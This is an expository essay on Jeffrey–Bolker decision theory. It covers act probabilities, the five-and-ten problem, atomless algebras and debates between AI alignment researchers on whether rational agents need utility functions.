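The betting arguments assume that probabilities are betting rates. Rabinowicz rejects this assumption for an agent's current options, because a bet on taking the $10 gives her a new reason to take it. What she would pay for the ticket therefore doesn't measure how confident she was before we offered it. To avoid this problem, he has her agree to a price without knowing whether she will have to buy the ticket or sell it. If she has no idea which it will be, the agreement gives her no new motive. If she also judges such agreements by their worst expected result, she will accept only a price that matches her probability. He admits that people are hardly ever so completely ignorant.

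Levi allows that one can separate probabilities from betting rates, but he thinks that an agent's probabilities for her own options are then useless to her. Spohn agrees, because an agent chooses the act she likes best, however probable it is. Elliott answers that a belief can exist without having a role in a decision. Savage's theory, for example, makes no use of how much someone would like it to rain, but she may still have a preference about it. Elliott also finds it odd that a belief should vanish during a choice. For example, he is confident today that he will choose a drink with caffeine tomorrow, and afterwards he will be confident that he did. On Levi's view, he would have to lose this confidence while choosing and then regain it. Updating on evidence by conditioning does not change beliefs in that way.

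The probability of an act also seems to matter in some cases. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, discusses one that Andy Egan devised as a counterexample to causal decision theory. You are considering whether to shoot a king. Killing him is worth 10, missing is worth −10, and doing nothing is worth 0. About 30% of people like you have a brain lesion that would make them miss. Of those with the lesion, 70% have the nerve to shoot, compared with 10% of the others. At the start, the causal formula makes shooting worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. But the probability that you have the lesion, given that you shoot, is 0.21/0.28 = 0.75, so if you became certain that you would shoot, shooting would be worth −5.

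Joyce argues that you should not act on the initial value of 4 for shooting, because it leaves out your inclination to shoot, which is evidence that you have the lesion. As you account for this evidence, the lesion becomes more probable and shooting less attractive. Deliberation settles when the lesion is 50% likely and both options are worth 0. If you keep your original views about how the lesion affects behaviour, you then think it 40% likely that you will shoot. This reasoning requires you to assign some probability to your own act.

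Joyce accepts that it would be absurd to choose an act because one is likely to choose it. Jeffrey's formula does not lead to this, because an act's desirability depends on what is probable given the act, not on how probable the act is.

Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, think that much of the dispute is about words. For Ramsey, a degree of belief is a disposition to bet, so an agent has no degree of belief about an act she is still considering. She decides whether she will do it rather than finding out. Joyce describes the same process as the growth of a belief that makes itself true. Liu and Price argue that everyone in the dispute can accept what Joyce calls evidential autonomy, the view that a deliberating agent may ignore her evidence about what she is likely to do.

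If Liu and Price are right, Jeffrey's theory can keep its probabilities for acts. But these differ from probabilities for the weather in a way the algebra doesn't represent. On their view, an agent deciding what to do may set aside her evidence about what she will choose, whereas she would be making a mistake if she ignored her evidence about tomorrow's rain.

### Certainty and the five-and-ten problem

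An agent that is certain what it will do raises a further difficulty. Suppose a machine is certain that it will take $10 rather than $5. The proposition "I take the $5" then has probability zero, so Bolker's axioms leave it out of the ranking. It therefore has no desirability, and the machine cannot judge that taking the $10 is better.

If the machine became certain of what it would do by comparing the two amounts, its certainty does no harm, because the comparison is over. Levi would say that it no longer has a choice to make. But a machine that can examine its own program might become certain before comparing the amounts. If it were certain that it would take the $5, taking the $10 would have no defined desirability, so its ranking would give it no reason against taking the $5.

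Researchers on embedded agency, including Demski and Garrabrant, discuss a logical version of this difficulty under the name of the five-and-ten problem. An agent that knows its own program has to take either a $5 note or a $10 note. The program searches for proofs about how much money the agent will have if it takes each note, and then takes whichever note the proofs favour. Now consider the statement

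S: if I take the five, I get $5, and if I take the ten, I get $0.

Each "if" here is a material conditional, which is true whenever its first part is false. Suppose the search turns up a proof of S. The agent then takes the five and gets $5. It does not take the ten, so the second half of S is also true. The agent can go through this argument itself, so it can prove that if S is provable, S is true. By a theorem the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement. So there is a proof of S, and if the agent finds it before a better one, it takes the five without having proved anything false.

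Jeffrey's formula uses the probability of getting $0 given that the agent takes the ten, rather than a material conditional. This conditional probability is normally undefined if taking the ten has probability zero. The agent then has no estimate for taking the ten, instead of the misleading one the proof-searching agent has, but it still lacks a reason to take it.

### Keeping every option possible

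The simplest remedy is to require, as Bolker's axioms do, that every option have a positive probability. Every option then has a desirability, but that desirability may be badly wrong. For example, an agent can coherently be 99.9% sure that it will take the five and also sure that a genuine ten is a forgery, and it will not discover its mistake as long as it takes the five.

Designers can give the agent evidence by making it act at random from time to time. This costs something whenever the random act is a bad one. It can also mislead the agent about what would happen if it acted on purpose. Suppose a robot could cross a narrow bridge. Crossing on purpose is worth 10 and staying put is worth 0, but its random acts come from a fault that also spoils its steering, so a random crossing is worth −50. If the robot is sure that it will never decide to cross, any crossing would have to be a random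 one. Crossing then has a desirability of −50, and the robot stays where it is. If it instead gives a deliberate crossing a probability of 0.9 and a random one a probability of 0.001, crossing has a desirability of

(0.9 × 10 − 0.001 × 50)/0.901 ≈ 9.9,

and the robot crosses. Either expectation confirms itself.

Another remedy for agents that search for proofs is a rule that if the agent ever proves it won't take an action, it must take that action immediately. An agent whose proofs are sound can then never prove that it won't take the ten. But it also can't prove that it won't drive off a cliff, though its designers might want it to be sure of that. If flawed reasoning led it to such a proof, it would have to drive off. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the broader claim that nobody can always predict what a free agent will do, even with full information about the agent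 and its situation.

We could also require the agent to change its mind gradually. In a model that Joyce takes from Skyrms, the agent repeatedly multiplies the probability of each act by the act's utility and divides by the average utility of its options. If the five and the ten start out equally probable, the probability of taking the five falls from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/5 and 1/9, and is 1/1025 after ten rounds. It never reaches zero, so the agent can still compare the two. However, the method assumes that the agent already values the notes correctly. It also cannot help an agent that starts out certain, because multiplying zero by anything gives zero.

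Finally, we could give up the rule that conditional probabilities are ratios. The agent could then be certain of getting $5 if it takes the five, even though it is certain that it won't. Liu and Price note that Ramsey and several later writers treated conditional probability as basic. But Jeffrey's formula also requires a desirability for "I take the five and get $5", which has probability zero. Bolker's theorem does not provide this number, so we would have to supply it separately, for example as the utility of a possible world. Joyce's imaging method can likewise evaluate an act that the agent is certain not to perform, but it is hard to say which worlds are most similar to the actual one when the act is the output of a fixed program. Both methods also violate a strict reading of austerity, since they have the agent evaluate something it thinks will not happen.

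### What might have been

Readers of *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a post by Herrmann and colleagues, asked whether austerity leaves room for thoughts about what might have been. A co-author replied that such thoughts are often really about the future. Suppose you enter one of two rooms, find no money, and learn that there was $100 in the other. Thinking "I should have gone into the other room" is useful if you will face similar pairs of rooms later and can learn from this one.

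A critic then raised counterfactual mugging, a problem Nesov introduced in 2009. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she asks you for $100. If it lands heads, she gives you $10,000 only if she predicted that you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, being someone who would pay has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. Once you have seen tails, you are certain that the coin did not land heads, so an austere model no longer contains that possibility, and paying just loses you $100.

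The critic made the same point about a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The predictor puts $1 million in the larger box only if she expects you to leave the $1,000 in the other box even when you can see the million. An austere agent would get no more than $1,000 the first time. The agent might then change how it makes decisions to do better later, but this doesn't help if the offer comes only once.

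Jeffrey's framework can represent the advantage of being someone who pays, since before the toss this proposition has a desirability like any other. The conflict arises if we want the agent to keep acting on that earlier ranking after she has seen the coin, because she would then be guided by a possibility she knows did not occur.

### The envelope experiment

Another critic doubted that an agent can have a probability for every proposition she seems able to consider. His example is a seven-day experiment. Each day you choose one of two envelopes, one of which contains $100, and then forget the day's events. On the first day, the experimenters place the money at random. On each later day, they put it in the envelope you did not choose the day before. You cannot choose at random, so you make the same choice every day.

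The critic argued that if you are 50% confident that the money is in envelope 1 today, you should expect to win $350 over the week by always choosing envelope 1. But you can win only on the first day, so you should expect $50. If you think envelope 2 is more likely and choose it, the money will usually be in envelope 1. He concluded that "today" does not pick out a definite event here and that the proposition has no probability.

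The author replied that richness only requires a model to include the beliefs an agent has, and doesn't determine which beliefs she should have. The author agreed that "today" needs a precise meaning and mentioned several ways to give it one, but acknowledged that in some cases there may be no stable belief.

A more direct answer to this example is that the figure of $350 uses the same probability for the money's location whichever envelope you choose, as Savage's formula would. Suppose you think today is equally likely to be any of the seven days. Given that you choose envelope 1, the money is there with probability 1/7 × 1/2 = 1/14. Given that you choose envelope 2, the money is in envelope 1 with probability 13/14. If you think you are equally likely to choose either, your overall probability that it is in envelope 1 is 50%, as you said. But Jeffrey's formula uses the conditional probability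 of 1/14, which gives about $7.14 a day and $50 for the week. This answer still assumes that "today" can appear in a proposition, which the critic would not grant, but it removes his reason for thinking that every answer leads to a bad bet.

### Stretching Savage's terms

Savage's theory has no probabilities for the acts an agent is choosing between, however we stretch its terms. A third reader suggested that stretching them could make the theory rich too. An act would be whatever the agent ranks, a state would be whatever combines with an act to produce a consequence, and a consequence could be anything. States could then include facts about the agent's memory or her future decisions. Elliott's argument would still apply, because we can compare two acts in a given state only if the agent could perform either one in that state, so the state cannot settle which one she performs.

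The same reader observed that Jeffrey and Bolker ask the agent for preferences over a more structured and theory-laden set of objects than Savage does. This seems fair. Elliott doubts that a theory whose agents rank every kind of news can help anyone trying to explain belief in terms of behaviour.

### Representing control

Jeffrey treats acts as propositions like any others, so he doesn't have to separate the agent from her surroundings. But an agent deciding what to do needs to know which propositions are up to her. "I turn left" and "it rains" each have a probability and a desirability, but she can't tell from these numbers that she controls only the first. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* reports in a note that Herrmann thinks the usual theory needs some addition to represent how an agent comes to see herself as having control over something.

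Joyce has proposed one such addition. As Liu and Price explain, he distinguishes an act from the decision to perform it. He holds that an agent regards an act as under her control if she is certain that deciding on it would cause her to do it and that deciding against it would cause her not to. The robot at the junction could satisfy this condition for turning left but not for the other robots' turning left, even if it is equally certain that they will all turn the same way. But the condition relies on the notion of cause, which Jeffrey had hoped to do without.

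## Whether complete possible worlds are needed

A complete possible world settles everything, including the position of every raindrop and every turn every robot ever takes, so no robot with a finite memory could evaluate one. Jeffrey's formula doesn't require evaluating complete worlds, and Bolker's algebra contains no complete descriptions. But the algebra does contain descriptions that get finer without limit, which are also beyond a finite robot, and mathematicians can construct something very like possible worlds from it.

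### An algebra without points

The standard example of a complete atomless algebra starts with the numbers from 0 to 1. Suppose a pointer stops at a random place on this scale. The propositions about where it stops are the measurable sets of numbers, which are those with a well-defined length. The probability of each proposition is the length of its set, so "between 0.2 and 0.5" has probability 0.3.

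This collection still has indivisible members, such as "exactly at 0.3". To remove them, we count two sets as the same proposition if they differ only by a set of length zero. "Exactly at 0.3" then becomes the impossible proposition F. Every other member has a positive length, and we can split it into a left part and a right part of equal length, so no member describes a single point. We also can't say whether a proposition is true at a given point, because "from 0.2 up to and including 0.3" and "from 0.2 up to but not including 0.3" are now the same proposition.

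Ignoring sets of length zero also makes the algebra complete. At most n − 1 incompatible propositions can each have a probability above 1/n, so we can arrange any collection of incompatible propositions in a list, and the disjunction of a list of measurable sets is measurable. If we didn't ignore sets of length zero, some collections of single points would have no measurable disjunction.

An algebra can be infinite without being atomless. If the propositions are all the sets of whole numbers, there are infinitely many of them, but "the number is 7" is an atom, because it cannot be divided into more specific propositions.

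We could replace the pointer with an endless series of coin tosses. The first toss decides between the lower and upper half of the scale, the second halves what remains, and so on. A point is a complete record of all the tosses, and its probability is zero. Any atomless algebra with a countably additive probability has the same structure as this one if we can build all its propositions from a countable list.

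### Reasons for endless division

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an argument from further coin tosses and also points out that atomlessness resembles Savage's axiom about dividing states ever more finely. Someone who prefers Savage's theory therefore can't object to Jeffrey's for assuming atomlessness.

Broome gives a more philosophical reason. He argues that if every proposition can be broken down as Ann's swim can, none has a value independent of probability judgements, and we can't separate uncertain prospects from outcomes that are valuable in their own right. He considers this a strong, though not necessarily conclusive, objection to theories that rely on that separation, because complete possible worlds are plausible candidates for outcomes.

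Atomlessness alone doesn't rule out such outcomes. The weather agent can divide good weather by how a coin lands, but she doesn't care about the coin, so good weather is worth 1 to her however likely she thinks heads is. To rule out such outcomes, we would have to assume that every proposition has parts that differ in desirability. The swimming example makes this plausible for everyday propositions, but a long enough description might include everything Ann cares about.

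### Finite agents and finite problems

Many decisions, such as the traveller's choice between two paths, need only a few cases and no opinions about endless coin tosses. The pointer raises the same difficulty as the dart, since the agent has to treat each exact stopping point as impossible. Fishburn reports in *Subjective Expected Utility*, a review of such theories up to 1980, that Jeffrey later modified the axioms to allow propositions of probability zero, which then belong to the algebra but are still not ranked.

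If we know a finite agent's probabilities and desirabilities, we can easily extend them to an atomless algebra. For the weather agent, we let good weather be the part of the scale from 0 to 0.3, neutral weather the part from 0.3 to 0.6, and bad weather the rest. We then give every part of good weather desirability 1, the same as good weather as a whole, and do likewise for neutral and bad weather with their own desirabilities. But we can't always do this if we know only an agent's preferences.

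Take four incompatible cases W, X, Y and Z that cover everything. An agent ranks the fifteen possible propositions as follows, from best to worst:

- W
- W or Y
- W or X
- W, X or Y
- X
- W, X or Z
- W or Z
- T
- X or Y
- W, Y or Z
- Y
- X, Y or Z
- Y or Z
- X or Z
- Z

There are 25 ways to split one of these propositions into two others, and Averaging holds for all of them. Impartiality applies only to equally desirable propositions, and no two here are equally desirable. Continuity makes no difference in a finite algebra. So the ranking satisfies all of Bolker's conditions except atomlessness, but no P and D fit it. Y is worse than X, so "W or Y" can be better than "W or X" only if Y is less probable than X, which gives W more weight in the average. But "Y or Z" is also better than "X or Z", which is possible only if Y is more probable than X, which gives Z less weight.

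Bolker's theorem implies that we can't extend this ranking to an atomless algebra without violating one of his axioms. Such an algebra contains enough equally desirable propositions for us to detect the inconsistency using Impartiality. A theorem for finite algebras needs stronger conditions on preference instead. *Axiomatization of Jeffrey utilities* (Domotor 1978) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for this case.

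Such conditions are harder to find than the corresponding ones for belief. We showed that a ranking of five runners fitted no probability function by adding up four comparisons. In Jeffrey's theory, preferring A to B means that

v(A)P(B) > v(B)P(A),

which multiplies one unknown by another. We could treat the differences between such products as the unknowns and add those up, but we would then also have to ensure that they all came from a single v and a single P.

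Fishburn thinks this kind of difficulty affects subjective expected utility theory in general. In his view, any axioms that are both necessary and sufficient are bound to include some complicated ones with little intuitive appeal. His example is a condition for a finite version of Savage's theory, which its discoverer stated in terms of abstract polynomial rings. Theorists must therefore choose between simple axioms about an unrealistically rich set of propositions and obscure axioms about a realistic one.

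Finite algebras also make the probabilities much less definite. Suppose the weather agent ranks only the seven propositions she can build from good, neutral and bad weather. Then *any* positive probabilities for the three fit her preferences. If they are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, for example, we can give the three kinds of weather desirabilities of 1, 0 and −1. "Good or bad weather" is then worth 0, exactly like neutral weather, and the rest of the ranking is also unchanged. In the atomless algebra, the extra propositions about coins allowed her preferences to fix the probability of neutral weather at 0.3 and leave only the number c free.

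### Putting the points back

Marshall Stone proved in 1936 that every Boolean algebra, even an atomless one, can be modeled as a collection of sets of points. Each point is a consistent way of choosing, for every proposition in the algebra, either the proposition or its negation. This is close to what philosophers mean by a possible world. Each proposition corresponds to the set of points that include it, and in an atomless algebra no such set contains exactly one point.

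When a disjunction is infinite, one of Stone's points can include it but none of its disjuncts. This happens with T, which is the disjunction of "the first head comes on toss 1", "the first head comes on toss 2", and so on if endless tails has probability zero. In the late 1940s Lynn Loomis and Roman Sikorski separately showed how to avoid this problem. Any algebra with countable disjunctions has the same structure as some collection of sets in which we ignore certain negligible differences, much as we ignored sets of length zero in the pointer example. Fishburn therefore sees "no real harm" in imagining the members of Bolker's algebra as sets.

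We can also recover a utility for each point. Suppose the agent wants the pointer to stop as high as possible, and her desirability for its stopping between a and b is a + b − 1. Then her desirability is −0.3 for the interval from 0.3 to 0.4, −0.39 for 0.3 to 0.31, and −0.399 for 0.3 to 0.301. These numbers approach −0.4, so we can call −0.4 the utility of the point 0.3, although she never ranked that point. In general, the utility of a point x is u(x) = 2x − 1, and the desirability of any proposition is the average of u over its points.

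A car journey works in the same way. Dividing distance by time gives the average speed over any stretch of the journey, and taking ever shorter stretches gives the speed at an instant. Here v corresponds to distance, P to time, D to average speed, and u to speed at an instant. Bolker points out that u is the Radon–Nikodym derivative of v with respect to P. The Radon–Nikodym theorem guarantees that such a u exists whenever v and P are countably additive on sets of points and v is zero wherever P is.

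This u is not quite a utility for every world. We could change u(0.3) from −0.4 to a million without changing any proposition's desirability, because a single point has no weight in any average. The function also depends on the choice of P and D. If we set c to 0.5, the utility at 0.3 becomes −0.4/0.8 = −0.5, and the pointer is no longer equally likely to stop in any two intervals of equal length.

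### What the agent has to evaluate

Any preferences that satisfy Bolker's axioms could come from averaging the utilities of points. The claim that the theory does "without worlds" is therefore false if it means that no utility function on points exists. Jeffrey did not deny the averaging result, and he modelled his own theory this way in *Axiomatizing the logic of decision*.

The claim is more plausible if it concerns what an agent must evaluate and in what order. A theory that starts from worlds assigns Ann a utility for each world and derives the desirability of a swim by averaging. In Jeffrey's theory she can start with the swim, value it at 7, and consider cramp or drowning only if she has reason to. Her valuations must agree with one another, but they need not derive from anything more basic. If she has never considered anything finer than drowning, countless functions on points agree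 with all her attitudes, and nothing about her makes one of them her real utility function. A defender of worlds could reply that her attitude to swimming must depend on how she would feel about every complete way the swim could go. The mathematics is compatible with that reply, but the existence of u does not support it, just as the existence of an average speed does not show that anyone calculated it from speeds at instants. The order of evaluation matters most if an agent can't compute the values of worlds or may revise its basic concepts.

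Bolker's original interest in quantum mechanics suggests a more radical way to do without worlds. Bolker says the Averaging axiom still makes sense if propositions correspond to subspaces of a Hilbert space, as in some treatments of quantum mechanics. Such propositions violate an ordinary law of logic, because "A and (B or C)" can differ from "(A and B) or (A and C)". Sets always obey this law, so we can't represent these propositions as sets of points and keep the usual meanings of "and" and "or". Bolker reports that he never came close to proving the theorems he wanted about them, and he asked whether decision theorists could use the idea.

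### Refining one's options

London and Mohseni use endless divisibility to model people who are still working out what they value. In their example, an arborist and a baker want the same rare orange. At first each considers only sharing it or fighting over it. On reflection they notice different ways to share it. The arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker the rind, so both can get nearly everything they care about.

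The agent in this model starts with a coarse algebra that is part of a complete atomless one. She refines an act A by dividing it into "A and B₁" and "A and B₂", where B₁ and B₂ are incompatible propositions that she had not considered before and that together cover A. She can then choose between these more specific acts. Because the larger algebra is atomless, further divisions always exist, though she never has to consider more than a few at once. This is a reasonable answer to the objection about finite agents, since her attitudes cover only the distinctions she has drawn so far, not every distinction she could draw from the larger algebra.

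She doesn't know in advance what she will discover, but she has expectations about it. London and Mohseni make two main assumptions about these. The first, their reflection principle, requires the present desirability of A to equal the desirability she expects it to have after refinement:

D(A) = E[qu₁ + (1 − q)u₂].

Here u₁ and u₂ are the values she will give to the two specific acts, q is the probability she will give to the first of them given A, and E is her present expectation. The other assumption is that she gives positive probability to u₁ and u₂ being different. Their main theorem is that if A is one of her best acts, and refining it does not itself make her worse off, then her best option after refinement has a strictly greater expected value than A has now.

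The proof uses the fact that the larger of two numbers is never less than a weighted average of them, and is greater if the numbers differ and both have positive weight. Suppose the arborist values sharing at 5 and fighting at less than 2. She thinks reflection is equally likely to reveal two ways of sharing worth 8 and 2 or two ways worth 5 each, and in either case she gives the two ways equal probability. Sharing is still worth 5 on average, but she will choose the better way, so she expects 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.5. Reflection is worthwhile if the value she loses by reflecting is less than 1.5. If she loses the same amount with each further refinement and the expected gains shrink towards zero, she should continue until the next gain would be smaller than that loss.

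The theorem assumes that the agent can choose between the specific acts. Ann can divide her swim into a swim without cramp, worth 10, and a swim with cramp, worth −20, but this doesn't raise the value of swimming from 7 to 10, because she can't decide not to get cramp. London and Mohseni note that an agent may distinguish possibilities she can't choose between, so she may have only finitely many acts even if her algebra is atomless. Their result therefore applies when an agent discovers new options, but not every time she adds detail.

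The reflection principle also depends on the choice of P and D. London and Mohseni treat the utility function as unique except for its zero and unit, but Bolker's theorem guarantees this only for unbounded preferences. Suppose A is now worth 0, and reflection is equally likely to raise its value to 0.5 or lower it to −0.5. The average is 0, as the principle requires. If we set c to 1, assuming that nothing the agent ranks is as bad as −1, these values become 1/3 and −1. With equal chances they average −1/3, but A is still worth 0. The principle now fails because the agent's expectations about reflection are outside her algebra in the model, so changing c does not affect them. If we include the possible results of reflection among her propositions, their probabilities given A change to 0.75 and 0.25, and the average is 0 again.

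## Preferences without utility functions in AI alignment theory

AI alignment theorists study how to build AI systems that pursue what people want. They often describe an ideal agent by a utility function, which assigns a number to every complete way the world could turn out. Demski, in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), argues that a rational agent doesn't need one. The agent can have coherent expected values for propositions, as in Jeffrey's theory, even if there is no utility function from which they could be calculated.

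### Reductive utility

Demski's target is a view he calls reductive utility, which combines three claims:

- possible worlds are, more or less, physical configurations of the universe;
- a rational agent's preferences come from a utility function on these worlds;
- a computer program could calculate this function as accurately as we like.

According to the first claim, a full description of the world's basic physical facts settles nearly everything an agent could have beliefs about. The second claim then implies that an agent who knew those facts could not be uncertain about value. If someone cares about beauty or consciousness, her utility function has to identify them from a list of particle positions. The argument for the third claim is that an agent can't use a function it can't calculate.

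Demski admits that he may be attacking a straw man, and he later wrote that he had made the view more extreme than necessary. He wanted to make three separate points: we can define beliefs on propositions without starting from worlds, we can do the same for desirability, and uncomputable preferences then look less strange. He credits Jeffrey with most of this, but the point about computation, which he supports with an example, goes beyond what Jeffrey and Bolker discussed.

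### The button

An agent can press a button on any day. Pressing it is worth 10, whatever the day, and never pressing it is worth −10. We can write a world as an infinite sequence of digits, one for each day, with a 1 on the day the agent presses the button and a 0 on every other day.

No program can calculate the utility of a world from these digits. Suppose one could do it to within 1. Given only zeros, it would have to print a number close to −10 after reading finitely many digits, say the first 1,000. Given 1,000 zeros followed by a 1, it would read the same digits and print the same number, but the right answer is 10. A computable utility function therefore has to be continuous, meaning that worlds whose digits agree for long enough must have nearly the same utility.

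A supporter of reductive utility may be glad to exclude such preferences. An agent that has them can be content to wait one more day, every day, and so never press. Demski considers the preferences legitimate and shows that an agent can handle them without evaluating an infinite history. It needs only a probability that it will ever press, which it updates each day. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.2 for never pressing, 0.4 for pressing on day 1, 0.2 for day 2, 0.1 for day 3, and so on, halving each time. If p is its probability of ever pressing, the future as a whole is worth 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10:

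| Days without a press | Probability of ever pressing | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.33 | −3.33 |

After one day, for example, the remaining probability is 0.6, with 0.4 on a later press and 0.2 on "never", so p is 0.4/0.6. Pressing today is always worth 10, and waiting on day 1 is worth only 3.33, so the agent presses at once.

These desirabilities satisfy Bolker's continuity axiom, even though the utility function on worlds is not continuous. "No press in the first n days" narrows towards "no press ever" as n grows, and its desirability falls towards −10, reaching about −9.92 after ten days. Demski told a commenter that the computation is easier in Jeffrey's framework because probabilities there need not be countably additive. Bolker's continuity axiom does make them countably additive, but the example works anyway. The computation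 is easy because we gave the agent a number for "never" at the start. A utility function on points still underlies the desirabilities, as the last section explained, but in this example no program could calculate it.

### Logical induction

The table assumes an agent that knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. A real computer could know its own program and still be unable to work out whether that program ever presses the button. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced logical induction in 2016 to give probabilities to such mathematical questions. We can picture it as a market where simple programs trade tickets that pay $1 if a given statement is true. The prices are the agent's probabilities. They may be inconsistent at any given moment, but the method sets them so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

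Demski prefers an account of coherence that, unlike Bolker's axioms, lets an agent change its expectations in any way that does not make them too easy to exploit. The agent's estimate of how well things will go is the price of a ticket that represents value. The ticket may pay out as rewards arrive. Even if it never pays anything, like a collector's item, traders can bet on how its price will respond to news, and their bets make the responses more coherent over time.

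In the simple version of the button problem, an agent with any doubt about pressing later will press now. The problem is harder if waiting has some benefit. If a day's delay is worth 0.1, the agent prefers to wait whenever it thinks the chance of never pressing is below 0.5%, since 20 × 0.005 = 0.1. An agent that gives "never" some positive probability and updates by conditioning cannot wait forever, because each day without a press raises that probability, which approaches 1. Demski concedes that an agent based on logical induction could put off pressing forever, because logical induction doesn't guarantee correct beliefs about whether a program ever halts or whether an agent ever stops procrastinating.

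Such an agent could know, as each day passes, that it did not press that day, yet remain confident that it will press some day, without ever running into a contradiction. Mathematicians can consistently add to arithmetic a number larger than all the ordinary numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and this agent in effect expects to press on a day with such a number.

Demski treats the case as an alignment problem because the agent's designers might object strongly, though he doesn't call the agent irrational. There is no foolproof test of whether an agent will wait forever. He suggests that people's judgement should be the standard, so if they look at the system and tell it to press now, it should learn from that. He leaves open how it would learn.

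### Kosoy's objections

In a review of *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, the alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy agrees that ontology, the basic concepts in which an agent describes the world, poses a real problem. If we define an agent's goals in terms of one physical theory, it is unclear how those goals apply once the agent adopts a better one. But Kosoy thinks Jeffrey's framework only hints at a solution. A full solution would specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions and how their desirabilities change with observation, and would include a proof of something useful about the resulting agent.

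Jeffrey's theory does specify how desirabilities change with ordinary evidence. When an agent learns E, the new desirability of A is the old desirability of "A and E", which is how we calculated the table. This works only if A and E are already in the algebra, so it does not cover an agent that acquires a new concept. Demski's essay does not supply a rule for that case either.

Kosoy's next objection uses the same button with different probabilities. Suppose someone chooses a computer program at random by tossing a coin for each of its digits, and the agent presses the button on day n if the program halts after exactly n steps. We can calculate the probability of a press on any particular day, because only finitely many programs could halt by then. But the probability of a press on *some* day is the probability that a random program ever halts, called Chaitin's constant, which no program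 can calculate to arbitrary accuracy. Adding up more days gives better lower bounds, but we can't tell how far they are from the constant. The desirability of the future is 20 times this constant, minus 10, so the agent can't calculate that either.

Whether an agent can compute its desirabilities therefore depends on its beliefs as well as on its utility function. Kosoy doubts that desirabilities are often computable when the utility function is not. A logical inductor would at least have an estimate of Chaitin's constant to act on, but Kosoy is not convinced that logical induction solves the general problem.

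Kosoy also questions whether we need uncomputable utility functions, and would prefer to understand the computable ones first. In a separate comment, Kosoy added that discontinuous preferences can leave an agent without a best policy. If pressing the button on day n is worth 10 − 1/n and never pressing it is worth −10, it is always better to wait another day, but waiting forever is worst. Demski replied that such an agent could aim to limit its mistakes instead of looking for an optimum. He wants a theory that does not exclude preferences people may really have. One commenter gave a more natural example than the button, in which someone hopes that nothing will ever destroy all life. No finite stretch of history can show that this hope has come true.

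### A utility function on computations

Kosoy's remaining objection is that an agent can change its ontology and keep its utility function. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) describes such an agent. It is "infra-Bayesian" because it uses a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and judges each policy by its worst expected result over the set. One of its hypotheses about physics may describe the world in terms of particles and another in terms of fields. Its utility function depends on which computations the universe carries out. For an agent that wants diamonds, the relevant computations are simulations of the physics that defines a diamond. A construction called the bridge transform determines which computations take place under each hypothesis, so the agent can switch from a particle hypothesis to a field hypothesis without changing its utility function.

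Kosoy and Appel acknowledged that this seemed to put odd constraints on the utility function. The bridge transform always allowed that more computations were taking place than the physics required, possibly all of them. An agent that judges by the worst case must then assume that any computation it dislikes is taking place whatever it does, so it has no reason to prevent one. But people do want to prevent some computations, if a suffering mind is a computation. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren 2025) removes the constraint with a new version of the transform that starts only from possibilities with no unnecessary computations.

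This answers Kosoy's main reservation in the review. It also weakens Demski's case, since the problem of ontology no longer looks like a reason to give up utility functions. But someone still has to specify which computations count as a diamond or a happy person, and that may be as hard as specifying which arrangements of particles do.

### Whether the two formalisms are equivalent

One commenter saw no case against utility functions, which they thought were as reasonable as Jeffrey's framework and possibly equivalent to it or more general. On this view, the button example shows only that an endless row of digits is a poor choice of worlds. If the agent cares only about whether it ever presses the button, we can use two outcomes, "pressed" and "never pressed". A utility function that gives them 10 and −10 is trivially computable. Finding the probabilities of these outcomes is hard, but Jeffrey's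 agent has to do that too.

Demski conceded that he had offered only a plausibly more useful alternative to one particular view. But he replied that two outcomes are too few, because the agent observes what happens on individual days and its model has to include those days. If we keep the days in the model and attach utilities only to the two broad outcomes, we are valuing propositions instead of worlds, which is Jeffrey's approach. He also changed the example so that each day brings its own small reward. The agent then cares about more than whether it ever presses the button, so the two outcomes no longer capture its preferences.

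Given probabilities and a utility function on worlds, we can always average the utilities to get desirabilities. Demski had heard that one can also get a utility function on worlds from desirabilities, but had not seen how. The construction of points in the last section does this for Bolker's algebras, so the commenter is right that the two formalisms can describe the same preferences.

Demski's remaining claim is that Jeffrey's framework covers more agents if we consider only what they can compute. He thinks that computable utilities and probabilities always give computable desirabilities, while computable desirabilities need not come from a computable utility function. He says he has not shown this in detail. The button table supports the second half. The first half holds for propositions about finitely many days, but not for every proposition. If the agent with the random program cares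 only about whether it presses on day 5, which has some chance of happening, its utility function is computable, but it would have to divide by Chaitin's constant to find the desirability of "I press some day". Demski therefore needs to restrict which propositions the agent must evaluate.

### Goals in everyday concepts

Jeffrey's framework appeals to AI designers because a system can assign a desirability to "the patient recovers" while its model of physics is still crude. When it learns about atoms, it can add propositions about them without redefining recovery. But Kosoy pointed out that a utility function can also take a description in everyday terms, with the system using detailed physics only to predict how everyday things will behave. Kosoy and defenders of Jeffrey's framework therefore both reject the first claim of reductive utility. Under either approach, the system still needs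 a reliable way to tell whether the patient has recovered.

Demski sees no reason to assume that people will ever finish working out which concepts their values apply to. He gives the example of someone trying to reconcile the outlook of classical economics with that of a hippie, who can't simply average the two because they value different kinds of things. Demski wants a theory of preference that allows this work to continue indefinitely. Kosoy replies that human preferences are only partly coherent and change over time, and that an AI should learn empirically how they change, without expecting principles of rationality to predict it.

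London and Mohseni supply part of what Kosoy found missing. Their agent can add a new option by dividing a "catch-all" proposition that stands for everything it has not yet thought of. It can also revise its probability for the original act while refining that act.

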